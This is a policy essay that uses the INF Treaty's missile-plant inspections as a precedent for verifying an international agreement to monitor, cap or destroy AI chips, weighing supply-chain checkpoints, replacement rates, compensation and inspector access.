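The Americans wanted to watch the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant because it was staying open. It had assembled three of the banned missiles, the SS-12, SS-20 and SS-23, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The plant was in Votkinsk, a city in the Urals that was closed to foreigners.

The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains that the Americans had to be sure the Soviet Union wasn't smuggling out SS-20s disguised as the slightly larger SS-25. According to Harahan, the two missiles had first stages that looked alike and launch canisters of similar size and weight, and they left the plant in similar railcars. The most useful difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters in the SS-20 and 3.07 meters in the SS-25, so the Americans needed a way to detect a 20-centimeter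 difference inside a closed canister.

Article VI of the treaty, as published by the State Department, let a permitted missile have only one stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile, and the two stages couldn't be interchangeable. Without this rule, a factory could have made every part of an SS-20 under another name.

The United States wasn't assembling any missile that looked like a banned one, but for reciprocity it let Soviet inspectors monitor the gate of Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah. The plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II from 1982 until June 1987 and was still operating as a rocket motor plant. Both countries could keep inspectors in place for up to 13 years. They would lose that right if, after the second year, neither country assembled a look-alike missile for 12 months in a row.

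### What the inspectors could check

The first teams arrived on 2 July 1988. They had no right to enter the plants. The country that owned each plant had to maintain a perimeter around it and send every vehicle big enough to carry a missile through a single portal. The portal could have no more than one road and one rail line. The perimeter could have two other exits, monitored by sensors. Aircraft couldn't land inside it except in an emergency.

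The rules at the portal depended on the vehicle's size and on what its owner said was in it:

- If a vehicle was too small or too light to carry a banned missile or its longest stage, the inspectors had to let it go.
- If it was large and heavy enough but the owner declared that it held no missile, they could look inside. The owner then had to show that any big container in it didn't hold a banned missile.
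- If the owner declared a missile, they could weigh and measure its canister and take an image of the contents. Eight times a year, they could also have the front of a canister opened and measure the missile's stages, but the missile stayed inside.

Inspectors couldn't go inside the plants, but the protocol let them look inside the larger vehicles. Scher and colleagues write that inspectors couldn't go inside the plants or the trucks, which is right about the plants but not about the larger vehicles.

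At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. The Soviet inspectors used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check for cargo at least 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter, the size of a Pershing II's first stage. They also walked the two-mile fence at random times.

The Americans at Votkinsk patrolled a 4.7-kilometer perimeter. Up to 23 of the 30 inspectors worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, which sent engineers, electronics technicians, linguists and chefs. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in February 1991, also took 12-hour shifts watching traffic from a small metal building. She and her colleagues lived on about two and a half acres and had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave.

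### The dispute over X-rays

Opening eight canisters a year could deter cheating but couldn't rule it out. Suppose, for illustration, that the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year and ten were SS-20s. Inspectors opening eight canisters at random would have had about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. If only one of the 80 was an SS-20, inspectors would have had a nine-in-ten chance of missing it. The Americans therefore wanted an image of every missile that left.

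American inspectors planned to use an X-ray system called CargoScan. A cable would pull the railcar through a building, and inspectors would measure the length and diameter of the missile's second stage from the X-ray image. Getting the system ready took more than a year and a half. Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, Soviet engineers had to build a rail spur and a shielding wall, and the Americans had to ship and test the equipment. The two governments agreed on detailed procedures in December 1989, and the X-ray source was installed the following month.

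In late February 1990, Soviet officials raised objections about how the Americans would store CargoScan's magnetic tapes, how the two sides would operate the X-ray system together and whether it was safe. On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American commander at the site, asked to scan it, but the Soviet side didn't accept that CargoScan was ready for use. The railcar stayed in a building in the American compound, where Americans watched it constantly while the two governments argued. On 9 March, Soviet officials removed it without a scan, and two more missile railcars left the same day.

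Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its treaty rights. At his request, the Soviet side opened the first missile's canister, and his inspectors checked the other two railcars by hand. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without making the system less useful. By the end of March, CargoScan was scanning railcars.

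By then, the Americans had spent almost 21 months at the gate without the system they considered essential. They could still measure railcars and open canisters, which gave them some protection. Inspectors at a chip factory would need similar alternatives, because its owner could easily find reasons to object to a foreign machine that scanned the inside of its products.

### Where a gate could stand

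Scher and colleagues cite the monitoring of missile plants as a precedent for monitoring chip factories. But missiles left the Votkinsk plant fully assembled, while AI chips pass through several plants, often in different countries, before they are finished.

| Step | What leaves the site | Main location | What inspectors could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A computer file | United States; some in China | Nothing at a gate; they would have to study the file |
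| Logic fabrication | Silicon wafers carrying processor dies | Taiwan | The number of dies and, from their pattern, the design |
| Memory fabrication | Stacks of high-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Roughly how many AI chips the stacks could supply |
| Packaging | Processors and memory joined into chips | Taiwan | The number and type of chips |
| Testing | Working chips and rejects | Mostly Asia | Each chip's speed and serial number |
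| Server assembly | Complete servers | Several countries | Whether the tested chips arrived |

A gate at the plant that makes the processor dies would be much less useful than the one at Votkinsk. By a rough calculation, a standard 30-centimeter wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of the H100's. Factories move wafers in boxes of 25 that a person can carry, so one box could hold about 1,500 dies. Measuring and weighing trucks wouldn't reveal such a box. Inspectors would have to open every container or count the wafers inside the plant.

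Packaging is a better place to watch. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, dominates advanced packaging for leading AI chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, finds no current alternative of comparable scale or quality. Before packaging, the dies and memory are separate parts that can't run an AI model. Afterward, inspectors can count the chips and see the memory beside each processor. They could also compare the number of dies and memory stacks that entered the plant with the number in finished chips, rejects and unused parts, and the company would have to explain any difference.

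Testing comes soon afterward and would let inspectors record each chip's serial number and performance. They would also have to track rejected chips, since a company could label a working chip as faulty and sell it. Someone could divert chips before they reached a gate at the server factory, so checks there would mainly confirm that the chips recorded during testing had arrived.

The number of chips makes each of these checks harder. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If these were all TPUv7s, that was about 9,500 chips a day. A loss of 1 percent would be about 95 chips a day, and seven would be enough to exceed the draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

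Inspectors would therefore need automatic counters and probably access to the factory floor. Scher and Thiergart suggest human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews, inventory audits and records of each transfer of components. This would be far more intrusive than inspecting from outside the Votkinsk factory, and a chipmaker's production methods are among its most valuable secrets. Scher and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants and publishes guidelines for designing them to be easier and cheaper to inspect. Designers of new chip factories could follow similar guidelines, but TSMC's existing plants would need adapting.

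Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines resemble missiles in being large enough to count easily, since each is about the size of a bus. Inspectors could count them at ASML's gate and again at each chip factory. This would help inspectors see where a state could build new factories, but not what chips the machines already in use were making.

### Telling AI chips from other chips

Many chip plants pose a problem similar to that of the SS-25, because they can make both AI chips and phone chips. Scher and colleagues concede that monitoring is more complicated than it was for missiles because of "the difficulty of discerning a chip's function and capabilities from outward characteristics". They also think finished chips are easy to tell apart. Both can be true, because an engineer can examine a chip directly but can learn little about it from the outside of a closed box.

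X-rays might help here too. Chipmakers already use them to look for faulty joints inside packages. A fairly coarse image could show whether memory stacks sat beside the processor without revealing the fine circuits. CargoScan was similar, since the Americans needed to know the dimensions of one stage, not how the SS-25 worked.

Chips suited to both AI and other uses would be harder to classify than the SS-25, a single model whose dimensions both sides had agreed on. Chip companies keep releasing new designs, and workshops in China have already rebuilt gaming cards for use in servers. Gaming cards generally lack high-bandwidth memory, so an inspector who looked only for that would miss them.

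Negotiators could adapt the treaty's rule about look-alike stages by letting a factory make processors for phones or games only if they differed measurably from banned AI chips, such as by having no high-bandwidth memory and only slow connections to other chips. Manufacturers would then have to design these differences into their products. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no such rule.

Their Article VI does require the technical body to track each new AI chip from fabrication until workers install it at a declared site, and to monitor important inputs. Production would stop at any plant where inspectors couldn't track the chips. If a plant closed or switched to other products, inspectors would oversee the change and could then leave. Leaving seems safe if workers have removed the equipment for making AI chips, but it is riskier if the plant could change back. A similar worry kept inspectors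 at Votkinsk.

Article VI would also normally let member states sell each other AI chips, but it would require the council's approval for sales of chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues explain that most AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for many more. Without the approval requirement, a country could join the agreement, build up its chip industry and then withdraw.

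### Whose factories are they?

INF inspectors could watch factories only on American and Soviet soil, but many of the main suppliers of AI chips and their components are outside the United States and China. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes an annual AI index, reports that one Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, makes most of the chips in American data centers. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90 percent, and say that perhaps two or three plants can run the manufacturing process behind most AI chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung lead in high-bandwidth memory, and ASML, which makes the lithography machines used to produce advanced chips, is in the Netherlands. An agreement between the United States and China alone could not put inspectors in these places.

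The INF Treaty offers a partial precedent, since Soviet inspectors also visited American missile sites in five Western European countries. But the United States could remove those missiles because it owned them, and it does not own TSMC's factories.

Taiwan would be the hardest case. China claims the island as its own territory and objects when other governments treat it as a state, so it might refuse to sign an agreement alongside Taiwan. Taiwan's government would have good reason to fear Chinese inspectors inside its most important industry. Inspectors from a neutral country might be easier to accept, but China would have to trust what they reported.

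China would probably not accept a gate like the one at Magna, either. The treaty had ended American production of banned missiles, so the Soviet Union settled for watching a plant that no longer made Pershing motors. If TSMC continued making AI chips for American companies, China would most want to count those chips.

The United States would be more interested in China's own factories, since it has much less evidence about the chips they make. Stanford HAI describes Huawei's share of global AI computing as small but growing. Scher and colleagues mention China's emerging supply chain but still consider monitoring existing chip production quite feasible.

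China or another country might also build a secret factory. *How to Catch a GPU* considers this infeasible today for the most advanced AI chips because the plants are so large and complex. Even if it became possible, the paper argues, such a plant would be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied. Existing chips in an undeclared data center are therefore the more serious concern for now. Theft during transport is also a bigger problem if a small number of chips is enough to be dangerous.

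Export controls could slow the construction of new plants, whether secret or not. Members could refuse to sell lithography machines and other equipment to countries outside the agreement, and South Korea could refuse to sell them memory chips. But Scher and Thiergart warn that shared controls may fail if a country later decides to break the agreement. A country could also keep using equipment it had already bought.

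### How quickly factories could replace destroyed chips

A ban on production matters much more for AI chips than it did for missiles, because chip output is growing so fast. A simple formula shows the effect, though it is not a forecast and does not appear in any of the proposals.

Suppose that factories have made *N* chips so far, measured by computing power, and that this cumulative total doubles every *T* months. After *t* months, they will have made *N* × 2^(*t*/*T*) chips in all, of which *N* × (2^(*t*/*T*) − 1) are new. If states destroyed a share *d* of the original *N*, the factories would have replaced them once the new chips equaled *d* × *N*. Solving for *t* gives

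*t* = *T* × log₂(1 + *d*)

If states destroy half the chips and *T* is nine months, the factories need about 5.3 months to replace them (9 × log₂(1.5) ≈ 9 × 0.585 ≈ 5.3).

The nine-month figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. *T* in the formula, however, is the doubling time of all capacity made so far. Total and new capacity would double at the same rate if growth had been steady for long enough, but new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and then slowed, so the total has recently grown somewhat faster than the quarterly additions. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025, which makes *T* about 7.6 months. A more recent estimate, from November 2026, is that capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, which makes *T* about 8.7 months.

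| Share destroyed | Replaced if *T* = 7.6 months | Replaced if *T* = 8.7 months | Replaced if *T* = 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 months | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |
| 50% | 4.4 months | 5.1 months | 5.3 months |
| 90% | 7.0 months | 8.1 months | 8.3 months |
| 100% | 7.6 months | 8.7 months | 9.0 months |

An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 would make *T* about seven months, but it includes the surge of 2023. Nine months is therefore slightly cautious, and the other figures would shorten the time to replace half the stock by only a few weeks.

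The formula applies to the whole world, not to any one country, and it assumes that every chip ever sold is still in use. Some have failed or gone out of service, so factories could replace the working stock even sooner.

It also assumes that the chips all disappear at once, whereas the missiles took three years to destroy. If chip production continued to double every nine months, factories would make 15 chips over three years for every one that existed when the destruction began. Shortages of electricity, money or factory space might prevent growth on that scale, but the parties could hardly rely on them.

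Growth might also stop for political reasons, since investors would hesitate to pay for new factories after governments had destroyed the previous chips. But with *T* at nine months, factories currently produce almost 8 percent of the existing stock each month. Even at that rate, they could replace half the stock in about six and a half months and all of it in 13.

### Watching, capping or closing the plants

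Monitoring chip production without limiting it would fit the main plan in the draft by Scher and colleagues, because inspectors would know where the new chips went. But states that had just destroyed half their chips could still replace them, and inspectors would only record the new ones.

A low enough cap on production could greatly slow the replacement of destroyed chips. At a tenth of the current rate, factories would need about five and a half years to replace half the stock and almost 11 years to replace all of it. Article VI lets the council set an annual limit that would allow for "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion". If states destroyed half the stock and the remaining chips lasted five years each, a cap that only let factories replace worn-out chips would still cut AI chip production to about 11 percent of its current rate.

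A cap would be harder to enforce than a ban, because an AI chip leaving a plant would be legal unless the plant had already reached its limit. Inspectors would need an accurate running count of the chips from every plant. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists this kind of inspection, along with checks that a factory makes only approved designs.

The spare equipment would be another problem. If a factory ran at a tenth of its capacity, its government could leave the agreement and quickly return to full production. The five and a half years would then shrink to about the six and a half months it takes at today's rate, plus the time needed to restart the lines. A cap would offer lasting protection only if the parties also removed most of the spare equipment.

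Closing whole plants would be easier to check. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a factory has shut down. Inspectors wouldn't have to examine its products or learn its methods. Closing TSMC's advanced plants, as Krueger's proposal might require, would also stop production of many phone and computer chips.

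Scher and colleagues mention banning all new AI chips as an alternative if monitoring and smuggling prevention proved infeasible. They note that inspectors would still have to check that factories had closed or were making only other kinds of chips.

A narrower option would be to ban AI chips and dismantle the equipment for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but keep open the plants that make processor dies. Most phones don't need either technology, so ordinary chip production could largely continue. A government that broke the agreement would have to rebuild the equipment for both before it could make today's leading AI chips again. It could still make processors that use ordinary memory, such as those in gaming cards, so inspectors would also need to monitor the largest of these processors.

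## What changes when the thing destroyed is a commercial good?

An SS-20 missile belonged to the Soviet state, and nobody outside the armed forces had any use for it. An AI chip might belong to Microsoft and run an OpenAI model that a hospital uses to answer questions. All three would lose something if the chip were destroyed, and so would the investors who paid for it.

### How the missile treaty avoided the dual-use problem

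A dual-use object has both civilian uses and uses that an agreement seeks to prevent. The INF missiles had no civilian market, but they raised a similar problem because a ground-launched missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Inspectors would have had to examine the warheads to tell the two apart, and both governments kept their warheads secret. The treaty avoided this by banning every ground-launched missile in the range it covered, so nobody had to prove what a missile was for. As a result, the armed forces lost conventional missiles too.

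An agreement on AI could copy this rule and require states to destroy every chip above some level of performance, whatever its owner did with it. Inspectors could apply the rule easily, but it would destroy many chips that nobody is worried about. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably ran smaller companies' models, generated images and sound, helped with biology research or chose what people saw online. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 about half of Meta's AI computing went to choosing which posts and advertisements to show people.

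Sparing those chips would be risky without inspections, because their owners could rent them to an AI developer. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that its competitor xAI had used for its own models.

One reader who objected to comparing Greenblatt's plan with nuclear treaties wrote that surplus warheads add almost nothing to the economy, while even very old AI chips can do useful civilian work.

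### Who would lose, and how much?

The American and Soviet governments could order their armed forces to give up the missiles, but most AI hardware is privately owned. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

The United States would therefore need a domestic law as well as a treaty. Scher and colleagues give two precedents. After the country ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 to make companies comply with it. After the country ratified the Montreal Protocol, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

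Companies that own AI chips often rent them to others. Anthropic, which rents most of its computing, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If a government destroyed a data center that Anthropic used, the owner would lose the rent and Anthropic would lose some of the computing it uses to serve customers.

Investors would lose money too. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the five big owners would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To keep building at that pace, they would have to spend savings, borrow or sell shares. Some of their investors are foreign, and many countries have signed treaties that require them to compensate foreign investors for expropriation. A government that destroyed a foreign company's data center could face a claim before international arbitrators.

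Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI data center it knew of in mid-2026, at New Carlisle, Indiana, had cost $35 billion and had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, or about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At this rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would have cost roughly $1 trillion to buy and house.

The chips alone would cost less. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 20 million would cost $625 billion. Both totals probably overstate what the hardware is worth now, since newer chips provide more computing for the money and used ones lose value. But the stock has also grown a lot. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1 percent of the world's economic output.

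The 2,692 missiles cost far less than $1 trillion. To reach that total, each would have had to cost about $370 million, many times what any government paid for a missile of this kind.

An agreement that also stopped construction would affect the wider economy. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking doubled as a share of American GDP, reaching 1.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI describes it as a leading source of growth in private investment.

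Many people would notice the loss of AI services. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* puts adoption of generative AI at nearly 53 percent of the population within three years, and adoption of AI among organizations at 88 percent. These figures don't measure how much people would miss it, since a student who tries a chatbot once a month and a company that has rebuilt its customer service around one both count as users. A government could borrow money to compensate the owners, but users would still be without the services.

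### Would governments have to pay?

The Takings Clause in the Fifth Amendment of the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest that the clause could help the government gather chips into central sites. The government could presumably also use it to acquire chips for destruction.

American courts usually base compensation on the property's market value, not on the profits its owner expected to make. A cloud company would get the market value of its chips, but probably nothing for the customers it lost. The valuation date would matter a great deal, because chip prices could collapse as soon as buyers expected a ban.

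The government might also argue that it owed nothing because it was removing a danger. In Miller v. Schoene (1928), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's order to cut down ornamental cedars that could spread a disease to nearby apple orchards, and the state didn't have to pay the owner for the value of the trees. AI companies could reply that a chip, unlike a diseased tree, does no harm just by being there. Courts could take years to settle the argument.

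Refusing to pay would also give powerful companies a reason to fight the treaty. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of Kokotajlo's plan, points to Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls on its chips. It argues that the pressure against destroying data centers and factories would be far greater.

But generous payment could encourage companies to build more. Suppose a company can buy a chip for $30,000 and expects the government to buy it back for $36,000, a markup like the one Krueger suggests. A million chips would bring a profit of $6 billion, so the company would order as many as it could. Even a promise to repay only the original cost would make data centers a safer investment, because investors would keep the profits if no agreement came and get their money back if one did.

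The government could remove most of this incentive by paying only for chips made before the talks became public. The date of manufacture would work better than the date of purchase, because a buyback most needs to attract smuggled and forgotten chips, whose holders may have no receipts. The manufacturer could use each chip's serial number to look up when it left the factory. Inspectors would still have to test the chips for fakes.

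If a treaty required each side to destroy half of its AI chips on some future date, governments, like companies, would be tempted to build more first. NATO also built up before the INF Treaty, and its deployment of Pershing missiles gave Moscow something to gain from a deal. But the Pershings sat unused during the negotiations, whereas extra AI chips could be training models the whole time.

### How inspectors could check chips that keep running

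Most of the economic loss disappears if the chips keep working under inspection, as the draft by Scher and colleagues proposes. Under Article VII of the draft, inspectors could install cameras and meters and use security features in the chips. Operators would also declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could check those declarations by having some of the work repeated.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, such a system would have to show inspectors that the declared work is real and follows the rules. It would also have to show them that no large-scale work has gone undeclared, at known or hidden data centers.

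Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 H100s spent a month answering customers' questions. Inspectors could regenerate a random sample of the answers, then add up the operations needed for all the declared work. They could compare this total with what the chips could have done, estimated partly from their power use. A gap could mean the operator had secretly trained a model.

This comparison would have to be very accurate. By a rough calculation that isn't in the proposals, 10,000 H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. The draft's limit of 10^24 operations for a training run is less than 4 percent of that, so an inspector whose estimate was off by 4 percent could miss a forbidden run in one hall in one month. At a site with 100,000 chips, an error of 0.4 percent would be enough to miss one.

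Baker and colleagues are looking for larger violations, which use thousands of chips for several months and would leave a wider gap. Even so, they say researchers still need better ways to predict how efficiently a cluster should do a given job and how much power it should draw. They describe six sources of evidence:

| Source of evidence | What it could show | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
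| Security features in the chips | A record of what each chip did | Unsolved technical problems; some chips might need replacing |
| Taps on the network | Whether data passing between chips matches the declared work | Untested equipment and methods of analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate, trusted computers |
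| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions in the official account | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites or secret work | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think each of these could eventually be enough by itself to verify compliance. Governments could use the last three now with relatively little preparation. The first three could probably be evaded until engineers had done much more work on them.

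In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly conclude that states can't verify rules on data-center computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. One version of their plan would put special monitoring hardware in data centers. The two sides would also build a data center that both had checked, where they could analyze the results without exposing secrets. Harack and colleagues assume difficult conditions, such as developers training large models across many small sites and armies using AI for secret work that the agreement also covers.

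Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think governments could start now by sending human inspectors into AI companies. American and Chinese inspectors would get read-only access to messages, work logs, computer code and records of chip use. Companies already keep much of this information, and many record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could question staff, use AI to search the records and closely examine the jobs using the most computing. Choussat and Khoja believe this would be enough to enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI doing AI research by itself.

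These estimates differ partly because Choussat and Khoja accept a large loss of secrecy, while Harack and colleagues look for methods that a government could accept even for its most secret work. If governments insist on that much protection, inspected use may have to wait several years. Destruction could start sooner because it doesn't depend on these methods.

### What continued use would cost

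Inspection would also impose burdens, though they may be modest. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending Plan A, compares the plan's rules with American controls on medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, as chip factories, buyers and data centers would under Plan A. The essay's guess is that this would raise chip prices by a few percent and make the chip industry more heavily burdened than about 95 percent of American industries, up from about average today.

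The comparison with medicines is useful for estimating paperwork but less useful for judging whether governments would agree, because pharmacy inspectors don't work for a rival power.

Continued use could also make a later breakdown more dangerous. Under Plan A, the stock of AI chips would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while restrictions held back the software. Forethought worries about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems. Kokotajlo's team estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make such an explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would otherwise take a year would take about two weeks with the hardware of 2033 and less than a day with the hardware of 2040.

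Forethought leans toward stopping the growth in hardware first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if that proved safer. Cutting back hardware after letting it grow would be much harder, because governments would have to destroy data centers and factories that people had come to depend on. Forethought concedes that AI might be easier to control if progress came from more hardware rather than new software, so it isn't sure which approach is safer.

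A freeze on new hardware would still cost chipmakers and data center builders a great deal, but the chips already in use could keep running. It would also reduce the cost of destroying chips later.

### What inspectors would learn

American inspectors learned the number, size and weight of Soviet missiles, but Soviet crews could remove the most secret parts before destruction. A company could likewise erase its storage drives before its chips were destroyed. Inspectors would still see the chips' types and serial numbers, and perhaps how the company had connected them. A competitor might find those details useful, but they wouldn't reveal the company's models.

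Inspectors who monitored working chips could learn much more than the Soviet inspectors who watched workers saw up cruise missiles at Davis-Monthan. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a company planning a medium-sized training run would first have to show inspectors all its code and data, which might include medical records, bank details or classified documents. Inspectors couldn't take away data or storage devices, but they could remember a clever training method.

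Choussat and Khoja argue that AI companies can't keep such secrets from governments anyway, because employees change jobs and publish their research, and a foreign state can bribe staff or hack computers. This is partly true, but stealing secrets takes time and may yield only some of them, while an inspector could read the whole archive. American companies might also have more to lose, since the United States is ahead in AI.

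Military data centers would be even harder. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites use more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors. This might make the agreement acceptable to armies and intelligence agencies, but the other side would have good reason to suspect the sites it could see least. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different rules for different sites could also seem unfair.

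The monitoring equipment could be used for spying. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides examine it thoroughly and limit what it can do. If the equipment could also shut down chips, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Shredders and scales would need checking too, but they would offer much less opportunity for spying.

### Is the Chemical Weapons Convention a closer precedent?

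Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has required its member states to destroy their chemical weapons and to destroy or convert the plants that made them, while allowing the civilian chemical industry to continue under inspection. The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the destruction and conversion and inspects the civilian industry.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats chemicals differently depending on their uses. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no ordinary civilian use, so states have to destroy their stocks. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but manufacturers also use it to make plastics, so companies can still produce it, and governments declare the plants that make large amounts.

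| | INF Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Agreement to destroy AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main owners of what is destroyed | Governments | Governments | Companies |
| Civilian use of what is destroyed | None | Almost none | Extensive |
| Industry that continues | Plants making permitted missiles | Civilian chemical industry | Makers of other chips, and data centers that remain |
| Inspectors | The other country | An international organization | Undecided |

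The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent than the INF Treaty for an agreement that lets most AI chips keep running. Under it, governments open private companies to international inspectors and control chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. It is a weaker precedent for destroying chips, because the weapons it eliminates had almost no civilian customers, whereas AI chips, like phosgene, have many.

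Chemical weapons plants are a partial exception, because some chemical equipment can make more than one product, and states still destroyed most of the plants they declared. But states had built or adapted those plants to make weapons, so losing them mattered little to civilian customers.

The Montreal Protocol may be a more relevant precedent for giving up a commercial product. It phased out production of profitable chemicals that companies used in refrigerators and spray cans, but it didn't require people to destroy the refrigerators they already had. A similar agreement on AI would stop production of new chips and let the existing ones wear out. If every chip lasted five years, the last would be gone five years after production stopped, whereas the INF Treaty eliminated its missiles within three years. Chip owners would have a weaker claim to compensation because they could keep using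 what they had bought.

This would be cheaper than destruction, but AI developers have no equally good substitute for AI chips, whereas refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals. Nobody knows exactly how long the chips last, and the repair workshops in China suggest that owners would keep some running as long as possible. In the meantime, inspectors would have to monitor how owners use the chips, which involves problems that haven't been solved.

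### What 33 earlier treaties suggest about inspectors

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examines how states checked compliance with 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, covering 99 separate arrangements. The analysis came out of a two-day research event at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026.

Treaties between two countries, such as the INF Treaty, used the parties' own inspectors in 95 percent of cases, while treaties among many countries used inspectors from an international institution in 47 percent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two countries can organize visits to each other, but a large group would struggle to coordinate hundreds of visits. International inspectors' findings are also harder to dismiss as political.

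International inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors from the parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency leaves cameras and seals in nuclear plants. All ten clauses that barred interference with a state's satellites and other national technical means were in treaties between two countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest putting such a clause in an AI treaty with many members, which would be new.

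These patterns show what governments have chosen, not what worked best. An agreement to destroy only American and Chinese chips could still use inspectors from each side, as the INF Treaty did. If it also covered chips in Europe, the Persian Gulf and Southeast Asia, an international inspectorate would make more sense. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new one modeled on the OPCW. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. They want some unusual readings to trigger an inspection automatically because governments have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

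They also identify three ways in which AI differs from earlier arms control. The first is dual use. Unlike sarin, which is itself a weapon, a cluster of AI chips can do useful or dangerous work, so an inspector who finds one has to judge how it is being used. Destroying the chips would make that judgment unnecessary, but it would also end the useful work.

An AI inspectorate would also have to compete for staff with the companies it inspected. Inspectors at the OPCW and the nuclear agency earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Higher salaries need not be an obstacle, since five hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $500 million a year, or 0.05 percent of $1 trillion in annual AI spending. It might be harder to keep inspectors from later taking what they had learned to a competitor of the companies they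 inspected. An agreement on destruction would need fewer of these specialists, since technicians could run most of the tests and count the chips.

The last difference is how quickly the technology changes. The chemical treaty's inspection rules from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons haven't fundamentally changed, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every six to 24 months. Rules about which models a company may train would need constant revision, while instructions for grinding up a chip would need revision only when manufacturers changed how they build chips.

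## Would destruction by the leading states answer the charge that AI limits entrench them?

If the United States and China asked other countries to stay below a limit on AI chips, those countries could object that the two had waited until they were ahead. Governments have made this complaint about nuclear weapons for decades. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their weapons in return for a loosely worded promise to negotiate disarmament, while the other members promised never to build any. India refused to join and calls the treaty discriminatory.

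American AI companies have given other countries some reason for suspicion. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, calls it "essential that the US and its allies stay ahead" of authoritarian governments. A Chinese official who read that would probably wonder what an American proposal for limits was meant to achieve.

The leading states could answer this charge by destroying some of their own hardware first. The INF Treaty looks like evidence that great powers will do this.

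### What the superpowers gave up and what they kept

The treaty bound only the two strongest nuclear powers, not Britain, France or China. Both had to destroy all their banned missiles, so the Soviet Union, which had more, destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. Chekov (2024), in *Five Years without the INF Treaty*, explains that the Soviet Union kept large reserves that it planned to deploy only just before or during a war. By his count, 1,169 Soviet missiles were not deployed, compared with 404 American ones.

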